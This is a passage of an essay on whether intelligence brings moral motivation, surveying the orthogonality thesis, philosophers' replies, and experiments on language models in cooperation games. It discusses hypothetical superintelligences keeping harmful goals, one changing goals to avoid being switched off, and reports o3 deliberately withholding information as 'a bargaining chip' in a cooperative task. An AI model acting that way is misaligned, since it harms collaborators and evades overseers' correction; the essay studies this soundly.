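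Müller and Cannon imagine an advanced Go program that can figure out how to win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or by killing everyone. Those who fear such machines expect it to have these thoughts, but not to think that stabbing people hurts them or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to question whether it was worth doing, and they see no reason why a more intelligent machine could not question its own goal in the same way.

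Müller and Cannon discuss two ways to rescue the original argument. One is to claim that no goal is better than any other, which would leave nothing to reason about when choosing goals. But people who said this could call human extinction a risk only by their own standards. The other is to claim that a machine might have moral insight without being motivated to act on it, which moral internalists deny is possible. Müller and Cannon don't conclude that AI is safe, because they think a machine with great instrumental intelligence could do serious damage. They also allow that they may have made a mistake.

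Another of their examples works less well. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general who must keep working out which goals matter, and who may give up a battle to win the war. But the general still wants to win the war, so she is only choosing better means. The adult who lets the child win likewise already cares more about the child than about chess. Widening the frame also doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion, since another adult might decide the child needs to learn how to lose.

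### Häggström's reply

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, because people can, and it would by definition surpass them. He expects it would sometimes do so but rarely change those goals.

He imagines a machine whose final goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. Something prompts it to consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two is the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. The exceptions are cases like the earlier one, in which a machine changes its goals because its programmers would otherwise switch it off.

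The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a stable final goal of this kind.

Häggström also distinguishes the ability to consider a thought from the ability to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent mind can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to conclude that it is. The Go program can consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the answer is no, and the program gets it right because it is intelligent. If "better" means "leads to less suffering", the program may agree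 that keeping promises is better but have no reason to care, just as an atheist can know which foods are kosher and still eat a bacon sandwich.

This is a good answer to the objection that the distinction is arbitrary. The program can have every thought on Müller and Cannon's list without changing what it does. It could even understand morality better than any human, in the sense of knowing what suffering is and why people think it matters.

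Häggström also suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. He thinks the nearest human equivalent to the paperclip machine is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. But a mind with several goals can use one to criticize another. Many addicts wish they did not want the drug, and some give it up, often because they care about someone they are hurting.

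His argument is therefore most convincing for a machine with a single, precisely defined final goal. Reflection could do much more to change a mind with many vague and conflicting goals, as Müller and Cannon expect. Which kind of mind an advanced AI has will depend on how people build it, and greater intelligence would not by itself turn one kind into the other.

### Whether there are moral truths to find

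Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if three things were true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and discovering them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination a tall order. The growth step doesn't depend on the third claim, but the first two would make it much more plausible. Moral progress could then resemble progress in mathematics, where more capable minds generally discover more.

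Unlike mathematicians, moral philosophers usually can't settle their disagreements with a proof. Parfit believed that everyone has a reason to reduce suffering, whatever they want, but the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people's reasons all depend on their own aims. In the interview with Walker, Singer says that Parfit greatly admired Williams and could not understand how Williams failed to see the point. Singer explains that this worried Parfit because fundamental disagreement among intelligent, well-informed people casts doubt on whether there are moral truths at all.

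Singer believes that there are, and that reasoning can make progress even on Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and impartial concern. He and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek point out that evolution would have favored people who thought their own interests mattered more than those of strangers, rather than people who made sacrifices for unrelated strangers. The belief in self-interest may therefore be a product of evolution, like the students' reaction to the brother and sister, while the belief in impartial concern is more likely to come from reason.

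Walker objected that impartial ideas could also have spread because they helped large societies cooperate. Singer replied that selection requires some competitors to die out, and that humanity as a whole has had no competitors. He also doubts that impartial reasoning has much influence on the world yet, citing the wars in Ukraine and Sudan.

Singer claims only that this argument shifts the burden of proof onto the egoist. Even that is open to doubt, because evolution also explains true beliefs, such as the belief that fire is dangerous. The belief that one's own suffering is bad surely helped our ancestors survive too, and impartial concern depends on extending that belief to everyone. If Singer is right, though, a more intelligent mind might conclude that its own wellbeing deserves no special weight. It would then understand morality better and have less reason to ask whether morality benefits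 it.

Moral truths could also be bad for humans. Häggström discusses a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this would have reason to replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which it would convert almost the whole accessible universe to producing pleasure but leave us the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it.

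Even if there are no moral truths, intelligence can improve moral thinking. Singer points out that things would still matter to us, because we don't want to be tortured and may hate the thought of others being tortured. The philosopher Bertrand Russell denied that moral judgments are true or false, but accepted that people can reason scientifically about how to achieve a given end. If two people want fewer murders, for example, they can investigate whether the death penalty prevents any. More capable minds would be better at this and at noticing when their aims conflict.

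More intelligence would not bring two minds to agree if they wanted different things and neither had made a mistake. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there might be only a limited number of goals that a reflecting mind could settle on. Which one it settled on would then depend on the goals it started with. A mind might extend its concern for others much as Singer describes, but only if it had some concern for them to begin with.

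## Whether understanding morality moves an agent to act on it

People often know what they ought to do and don't do it. A man who promised to visit his sister in hospital may agree that he should go, then stay home to watch football. Even if greater intelligence brought perfect moral understanding, a mind could still fail to act on it, as he did, or have no wish to act on it at all.

### Cleverness, wisdom and desire

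Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* separates two abilities that the word "intelligence" can cover. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has chosen. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good goal, which comes from virtue. A con artist and a good doctor may be equally clever, but only the doctor can have practical wisdom. Aristotle also thought that vice distorts people's view of what is worth pursuing, so a wicked man would not become wise just by becoming cleverer.

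In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. People use reason to learn what is true and what causes what. Learning that a pill cures headaches will lead someone to take it only if they have a headache and want to be rid of it. As the philosopher G. J. Mattey explains, reason could stop someone from acting on an impulse only by producing a contrary impulse, and on Hume's account it produces none. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He believed that when people think their reason is fighting a passion, they are feeling two passions, one so calm that they mistake it for reason.

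Hume applied this to self-interest too. He thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer a smaller good for oneself to a larger one, or even the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. If he was right, a mind could work out that honesty would serve its long-term wellbeing and still not care about that wellbeing. Acting on the knowledge would also require a desire.

### From Socrates to Kant

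In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly. He says that people who seem to give in to temptation have made a mistake of measurement, because a pleasure close at hand looks bigger than it is, just as a nearby object does. They would make the right choice if they could measure correctly.

On this view, more knowledge would make people act better. But Socrates has them measure their own pleasures and pains. Better measurement would help a man who drinks too much tonight and regrets it tomorrow. It would give him a reason not to hurt a stranger only if hurting her made his own life worse, which Socrates believed but had to argue for separately.

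Kant thought that recognizing a duty can move a rational being who has no prior desire to fulfill it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines a ruler who threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but Kant thinks he would admit at once that he could. A follower of Hume can answer that the man already cared about honesty, or about the person he was told to betray.

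Kant distinguished this kind of rationality from cleverness. In his example, a nation of devils is intelligent enough to design a good constitution but has no good will. So even if Kant was right about duty, skill at planning would not be enough to make a mind moral.

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from what it takes to act at all. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and some degree of wellbeing, and must therefore claim a right to them and, to be consistent, grant every other agent the same right. The move from needing something to having a right to it is doubtful. Two chess players may each need to win their last game to become champion, and each can see that the other needs it just as much without concluding that either has a right to win.

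### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) gave the best-known statement of the opposing view in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that intelligence and final goals "are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

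Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only instrumental intelligence, which is close to Aristotle's cleverness, and he deliberately avoids the word "rationality". Parfit described a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight discomfort next Wednesday. Parfit considered him irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether he is, because such a man could still be a brilliant planner.

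The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals. A goal belongs to an agent only if it affects the agent's decisions, and this may take some intelligence. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. If true, it refutes the claim that *every* sufficiently intelligent mind will have moral goals, but it leaves open whether most would.

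Hume's theory supports the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them, as the desire for football did for the man with a sister in hospital. A highly intelligent mind might also never form those beliefs, or its workings might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, partly in response to arguments like Gewirth's and Waser's. He considers the thesis false if taken literally, because some goals conflict with intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He claims that highly intelligent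 agents could exist with more or less any other final goal.

His argument begins with AIXI, a theoretical program that would be about as good as any program can be at earning rewards, whatever the rewards were for. No real computer could run it. But if something like AIXI were asked to design a program that could exist in our world and would pursue a particular goal as effectively as possible, the result would be an intelligent agent with that goal.

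To deny Armstrong's thesis, someone would have to name a goal for which neither this designer nor a whole society could build an agent, even if the society were highly motivated and spent a million years trying. Armstrong adds that the motivation might be a powerful being's threat to destroy everyone unless they built the agent. He finds it extraordinary to think that they could not do it.

This is convincing as an argument about ability, since engineers can design excellent weapons they hope nobody will ever use. But the threatened society would not want the goal for its own sake, so the example doesn't show that a mind free to reconsider the goal would keep it. Armstrong says explicitly that he is describing agents that could exist, not how goals change as a mind learns, so his argument does not answer Müller and Cannon's objection, which concerned such changes.

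### What self-interest can do without moral motivation

The orthogonality thesis does not refute the argument from self-interest, which requires only that an intelligent mind care about its own future or about something it hopes to achieve. The mind need not care about morality or about anyone else. An AI that wanted only to count the sand on Boracay would have reason to keep its promises to the islanders if breaking them might get it barred from the beach.

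Bostrom and Armstrong both accept part of this argument. Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be better at recognizing which means serve its goals. Armstrong includes the ability to cooperate with similarly capable agents among the things almost any agent would find useful.

But conduct that rests on self-interest stops when it no longer benefits the agent. A man who visits his rich aunt every Sunday only because he hopes to inherit her house has no reason to visit once she irrevocably signs it over to him or to a charity. Until then, his visits may look just like those of a niece who loves her. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would likewise stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose.

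The thesis therefore matters most once treating others well no longer benefits the agent. If it is true, we can't assume that a mind will go on treating others well out of moral concern just because it is intelligent. Bostrom does mention that an agent might have the final goal of becoming motivated by compassion. The nephew might likewise wish he loved his aunt, but intelligence alone would not give him that wish.

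### Dung's two replies

Dung defends the orthogonality thesis against two arguments, one of which is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, as Müller and Cannon's objection implies. Dung also discusses Railton's version, which suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant facts have a common root. If so, engineers might be unable to remove the moral ability without seriously damaging the ability to respond to evidence.

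Dung answers that the thesis is about final goals, not moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and not care about acting on them. Like Häggström, Dung expects it would usually keep its goals, because changing them would not serve the goals it already had.

People do change their goals, though. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This is hard to believe, because in 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in a protest over their status as prisoners. Either their final goals were something other than biological drives, or people can act against their final goals for a cause they have come to believe in.

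He also suggests, more plausibly, that machines may differ from us because training sets their goals independently of their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for certain results and adjusts itself to earn more. Developers can make programs excellent at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to go in circles forever because that earned them points.

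But Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system with the broad abilities of a superintelligence using any reward they chose. If they couldn't, those abilities would place some limits on its goals, and Railton's suggestion could be true, with moral concern developing alongside other abilities. Dung's reply shows that we can't infer good motives from good moral reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that the two tend to develop together.

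The other argument resembles the combination of moral realism and moral internalism, which Häggström called a tall order. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths, and moral internalism is the view that judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it.

In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Hume's theory helps explain why realists would reject it, since the theory implies that a moral judgment can't motivate anyone by itself if it is just a belief about a fact.

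Many internalists also accept only a weaker view, on which moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine need not be either. But Dung grants the strong version for the sake of argument and replies with the example of an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that someone could behave like this, but deny that she really judges anything to be wrong. On their view, when she calls an act wrong, she may just mean that other people call it wrong.

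A machine could tell people that killing is wrong and then turn them all into paperclips. Strong internalism allows this and implies only that the machine never made a sincere moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting."

An opponent could insist that such a machine would lack moral knowledge and so wouldn't be a superintelligence, which by definition has every kind of knowledge that humans have. But this affects only what we call the machine. It could still plan, invent things and predict what people will condemn. Similarly, a surgeon who has never been able to feel pain may not fully understand what it is, but she can still learn what causes it, what relieves it and how to operate. Dung's reply therefore succeeds against anyone who uses internalism to argue that we would be safe.

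Even a sincere moral judgment might not be enough to make an agent act. Internalism implies that the judgment brings *some* motivation, but other desires may outweigh it. A father may sincerely believe he should quit smoking for his children's sake and feel guilty about every cigarette, yet still smoke twenty a day.

### Petersen on learning what to want

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues from views Bostrom already holds that a superintelligence with complex goals would tend to become ethical. Even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip can be only 20 nanometers long, and whether a clip counts if nobody can ever use it because all the paper and all the people have been turned into paperclips. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn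 what its goal was.

A machine that has to learn its final goal faces what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. It needs a standard for judging which answers are better, because without one it would only be changing its goal arbitrarily. But then that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along.

Petersen's solution is that the machine could seek coherence by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together, with none of them beyond revision. People seem to do something similar. In Dickens's story, Scrooge comes to value warmth and company more than money. He seems to have done more than find a better way to get the happiness he had always wanted, because "happiness" is too vague to guide anyone who hasn't worked out what it consists of.

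Coherence might not make a mind good. Kant and, more recently, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that it would, but Allan Gibbard replied that a perfectly coherent Caligula could try to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen therefore adds that a superintelligent program would know it could copy or divide itself. There would then be no sharp line between its future self and a different agent that inherited its goals, so it would plan for both in the same way.

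The machine would then notice that its makers had passed their goals on to it, just as it would pass its goals on to its successors. To find out what its own goal was, it would ask what its makers had intended, and conclude that they wanted paperclips people could use. Its makers had got many of their goals from other people, so the machine would end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

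If this works, an agent's concern for its own future becomes concern for others as well. Sidgwick saw the distinction between people as a reason someone might care only about their own happiness. A person who makes a sacrifice for their future self benefits later, but they may never benefit from a sacrifice for someone else. The distinction between self and others is less clear for a mind that can copy itself.

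The line between self and others becomes less clear mainly among agents that share the same goals. A machine could regard a thousand copies as itself and still regard humans as separate from it. Learning where a goal came from also doesn't commit anyone to its original purpose. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but they use contraception without thinking that they have misunderstood what they want.

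Petersen thinks there is only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. His argument uses five premises that he attributes to Bostrom and one of his own. If the six were independent, each would have to be about 82% likely for there to be a 30% chance that all of them are true. He also admits that the argument might not apply to a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely specified paperclip, because the machine would not have to learn that goal.

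### Whether intelligence comes with values

Heylighen also rejects a strict separation between intelligence and goals, but for a different reason. He argues that the two evolved together in living things, because animals needed to learn whatever helped them survive. Our eyes, for example, quickly pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the background.

Heylighen uses chess to show why a mind needs values to pick out what is relevant. A player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, far too many for any computer to check. The real world offers even more possibilities, and AI researchers call the impossibility of examining them all the frame problem. Heylighen concludes that a machine that judged everything by a single goal would be overwhelmed.

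But the values that direct attention don't have to be moral. A cat is good at noticing mice because it wants to eat them. Heylighen himself writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces wars and struggles for power to the instincts it produced. So even if evolved intelligence always comes with values, those values may not lead to treating others well.

Chess also shows that a program can use a single goal to learn what to ignore. AlphaZero played against itself, with winning as its only aim, and learned which moves were worth considering. The real world is much more complicated than chess, so a machine might need many more rules about what is relevant, but those rules could all serve one final goal.

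Heylighen's argument is more convincing for language models, because they learn what is relevant from human writing. He expects that a model asked to design a system to maximize paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, since almost nothing people have written makes that answer plausible. If he is right, it is because the model learned from people who value human life. An equally intelligent system that learned from something else might not share those values.

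### Education and the conduct of ethicists

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are independent. One of his reasons is that if the thesis were true, it might seem odd that education could make people morally better. According to Dung, Aaronson also notes that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Dung adds that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler.

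However, many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish. The regime fired them and threatened their lives, so they needed no special moral insight to oppose it. Other highly educated people supported it. Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics, was an enthusiastic Nazi, and nearly half of German doctors joined the party. In 1942, fifteen officials, eight of whom had doctorates, met at Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews.

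The thesis is also compatible with moral education. It concerns all possible minds, and humans are a small group of minds with fairly similar desires. A woman may change what she eats when she learns how farmers treat pigs. She needs the information, but it affects her because she already dislikes cruelty.

Ethics professors spend their careers reasoning about morality, so their conduct is a rough test of whether such reasoning improves behavior. In a 2014 paper, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields on eight issues, including voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. The ethicists had stricter opinions on some issues but did not behave clearly better on any of them.

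The gap was especially large for meat. Sixty percent of ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the figure for all the professors (38%). A later study of 417 professors in German-speaking countries also found that ethicists mostly behaved no better than others, although they reported eating less meat.

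Schwitzgebel had earlier checked which philosophy books were missing from academic libraries. Obscure ethics books, the kind that mainly professors and advanced students would borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing than similar books on other philosophical topics.

These comparisons can't show what the ethicists would have been like in another career. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are more drawn to ethics, and studying it brings their behavior up to average. All the professors were also highly educated, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of education in general.

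Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published a better test of cause and effect in 2020. They assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, with the option of watching a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

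| | Studied meat | Studied charity |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with meat, before the class | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases with meat, after the class | 45% | 52% |
| Students who said eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |

(The purchase figures cover purchases of at least $4.99.)

Learning about a moral question can therefore change what people do. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the argument, the video or the discussion caused the change, and the receipts didn't show what students ate elsewhere. The class may have affected students more than a career in ethics affects professors because the arguments were new to the students. Professors who have known the arguments for twenty years and still eat meat have probably got used to ignoring them.

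### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Psychopaths lack empathy and remorse but are, on average, about as intelligent as other people. If they know what is wrong and do it anyway, they are real examples of Dung's amoralist.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair asked 10 psychopaths and 10 other inmates of British secure hospitals about acts that hurt somebody, such as hitting another child, and acts that only break a rule, such as talking in class. Most people say talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. The psychopaths tended to say both would still be wrong. Blair suspected they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules.

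Eyal Aharoni and two colleagues later tried to remove this incentive. They told 109 prisoners in advance how many of the listed acts other people considered wrong even without a rule, so the prisoners couldn't look good by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores no longer predicted how well the prisoners told the two kinds of act apart, although some components of psychopathy did. Intelligence also predicted how well they did. It seems to have helped these prisoners recognize what others consider wrong, although those who did well were in prison too.

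*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, a 2010 paper by Maaike Cima and two colleagues, reports that 14 psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. The sample was small, and the researchers tested the offenders' judgments, not how much they cared. A 2018 meta-analysis found correlations between psychopathy and unusual moral judgments, but they were below 0.2. Psychopaths' moral judgments therefore seem to differ from other people's much less than their behavior does.

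An internalist can still say that psychopaths don't make real moral judgments and only know what other people call wrong. But a robbery victim is no better off if this is true of the robber.

Psychopaths often neglect their own interests too. In a 1987 experiment by Joseph Newman and two colleagues, prisoners played a card game in which the chance of losing money rose steadily from 10% to 100%, and they could stop whenever they liked. Psychopaths played longer and lost more than the other prisoners. When everyone had to pause for five seconds after each card, psychopaths stopped about as early as the others. They could evidently learn that they were losing, but they didn't use this knowledge unless something interrupted them. This supports the idea that better self-control would help people act on reasons of self-interest. It isn't evidence that the pause made anyone care more about other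 people.

### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Many people seem to expect intelligent machines to be moral. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine preregistered studies with a total of 3,895 participants. In some studies, participants read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, then learned that a breakthrough had made the AI or the man far more intelligent.

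Myers and Everett distinguished moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid hurting them. In the later studies, they told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals were. That definition is close to Bostrom's, so someone who accepted the orthogonality thesis might expect a more intelligent agent to have greater moral competence but would have no reason to expect it to have better motives.

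In one study of 365 people, participants expected the increase in intelligence to improve moral competence by 1.25 standard deviations for both Tom and the AI, and moral motivation by about 0.9. In another study, the increase in intelligence raised ratings of moral motivation about twice as much for the AI as for Tom. People who expected better motives also tended to expect the agent to be more trustworthy.

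In the study of 365 people, participants expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. They may have thought it would probably mean well but could do more damage if it didn't.

These studies show only what people believe about intelligent minds. Some participants may also have assumed that anyone able to build a very intelligent AI would have taken care to make it safe. More capable AI models do tend to agree better with human moral judgments, which gives some basis for linking intelligence and morality in current systems. But Myers and Everett attribute this largely to the training that developers deliberately give their models, and warn that a highly capable model without it would not show the same agreement.

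## What experiments on AI systems show

Language models differ widely in capability, and researchers can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times. That makes them useful for testing whether more capable systems cooperate more or reason better about ethics.

These experiments can't show whether a model pursues its own wellbeing. Models play for points, and nobody knows whether points make a model better off, so a model that gives them away may not be sacrificing anything. The models also learned from human writing, and their developers then trained them to behave in certain ways, so the results may not apply to other kinds of mind.

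### Reasoning and free-riding

Since 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They are better than earlier models at mathematics and planning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether reasoning models also cooperate more.

In one of their tests, a public goods game, four players each have 100 points and choose whether to put them in a shared pool, which the researchers double and divide equally. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 200 points. But a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so a selfish player keeps them. The researchers also used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give 100 points to a partner, who receives double. Each model played a single round of each game 100 times.

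| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

All four reasoning models cooperated less, but Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek's V3 rarely cooperated to begin with.

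OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between them. Li and Shirado therefore also had GPT-4o reason in steps. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it used 15 steps. This comparison is fairer because the model stays the same. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they included making sure of its self-interest, which would lead it to contribute less.

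The reasoning models mostly found the answer that earns more in a single round. This is evidence against the idea that more thought is enough to make an agent considerate, but not against the payoff step.

Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds without telling them the number of rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions. But the more copies of o1 a group contained, the less it earned, so o1's strategy worked best when few others used it.

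In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy got 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. Each copy could also join a group whose members could spend extra tokens to reward or punish one another. Each copy would earn 52 tokens a round if all of them contributed everything, and 40 if none contributed anything.

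| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Not comparable |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, all of which contributed less than the two ordinary models. Free-riding didn't earn them much, and the copies of o1-mini earned slightly less than they would have if none of them had contributed or punished anyone.

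The three o3-mini rows show the opposite trend, with the model contributing more when it reasoned more. But its earnings fell, probably because its ratio of punishments to rewards also rose, and each token spent on punishment took three from the other player. The researchers could afford only one run at high effort, so this trend is weak evidence that reasoning improves cooperation.

### Long games and long memories

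Many of these games may have been too short for cooperation to benefit the players. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the prisoner's dilemma and three other games for much longer, up to 500 rounds. They told the models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another and that they should aim for long-term rewards. A 99% chance of continuing corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99, which would have given Ana ample reason to cooperate with Ben.

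The researchers varied how many past rounds they showed the models, from none to 80. With no record, the models usually defected, and showing them one or two rounds generally increased cooperation. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the record grew. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown two past rounds and 21% when shown 80.

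Old defections seem to have kept provoking new ones, just as a parcel lost in the post could set Ana and Ben punishing each other for months. In one of the games, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation. The models then cooperated much more, so the harm came from the content of the long record rather than its length.

Reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it answered immediately, but in only 7% of rounds when it reasoned first.

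Cooperation also depended on what the models reasoned about. In the 10 combinations where cooperation stayed at 95% or higher, models wrote more about the future and less about past rounds and risks. To test whether forward-looking reasoning affected cooperation, the researchers trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of it from a public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. It also rose from 35% to 100% in a game about trusting a partner with money, which the training examples did not cover.

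The Mistral-7B result is the best evidence from language models for Waser's view that foresight leads to cooperation. However, 98% of the training examples ended with a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead.

### Helping at no cost

In all these games a player can gain, at least briefly, by not cooperating. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed that incentive. They put ten copies of a model in an imaginary organization and told them to cooperate to maximize its total revenue. Each copy had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. It could ask for them, and the sender lost nothing by helping, since it kept the information and earned the same either way.

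A simple program that always asked, always answered and submitted finished work at once completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%. OpenAI's o3 completed 17%, although the less capable o3-mini completed 50%.

Among the eight models, performance in this game barely correlated with general capability, as measured by how people rated the models' answers (*r* = 0.16). But with only eight models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8 would be compatible with this result, by the usual approximation. The study therefore gives examples of capable models that cooperate badly, but can't rule out that capable models generally cooperate better.

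A model might fail because it doesn't help or because it doesn't ask properly and finish its work. The researchers automated one half of the job at a time to find out which was the cause.

| Model | Ordinary game | Software makes the requests, the model decides whether to answer | Software answers, the model makes requests and submits work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
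| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The copies of o3 did their own work almost perfectly once software answered their requests, so lack of ability doesn't explain their poor result in the ordinary game. GPT-4.1-mini did badly both at its own work and at answering requests. The result for o3-mini is less clear. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game but did much worse when software answered them, so the automation may have changed how it behaved as well as revealing what it was willing to do.

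The models' written reasoning supports the idea that o3 withheld information deliberately. In 39% of the notes it wrote before acting, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote anything like this. Bargaining made no sense here, since everybody would have done better by answering every request.

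Yadav and colleagues then paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information, a tenth of what a completed task earned. This nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum, and raised GPT-5-mini's by 75%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Spelling out the best policy (ask for what you need, answer requests, submit at once) doubled GPT-5-mini's output. A small self-interested reason to help, or a plain description of what helping involves, therefore changed much of the behavior that the general instruction to cooperate had not.

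### Where more capable models cooperate more

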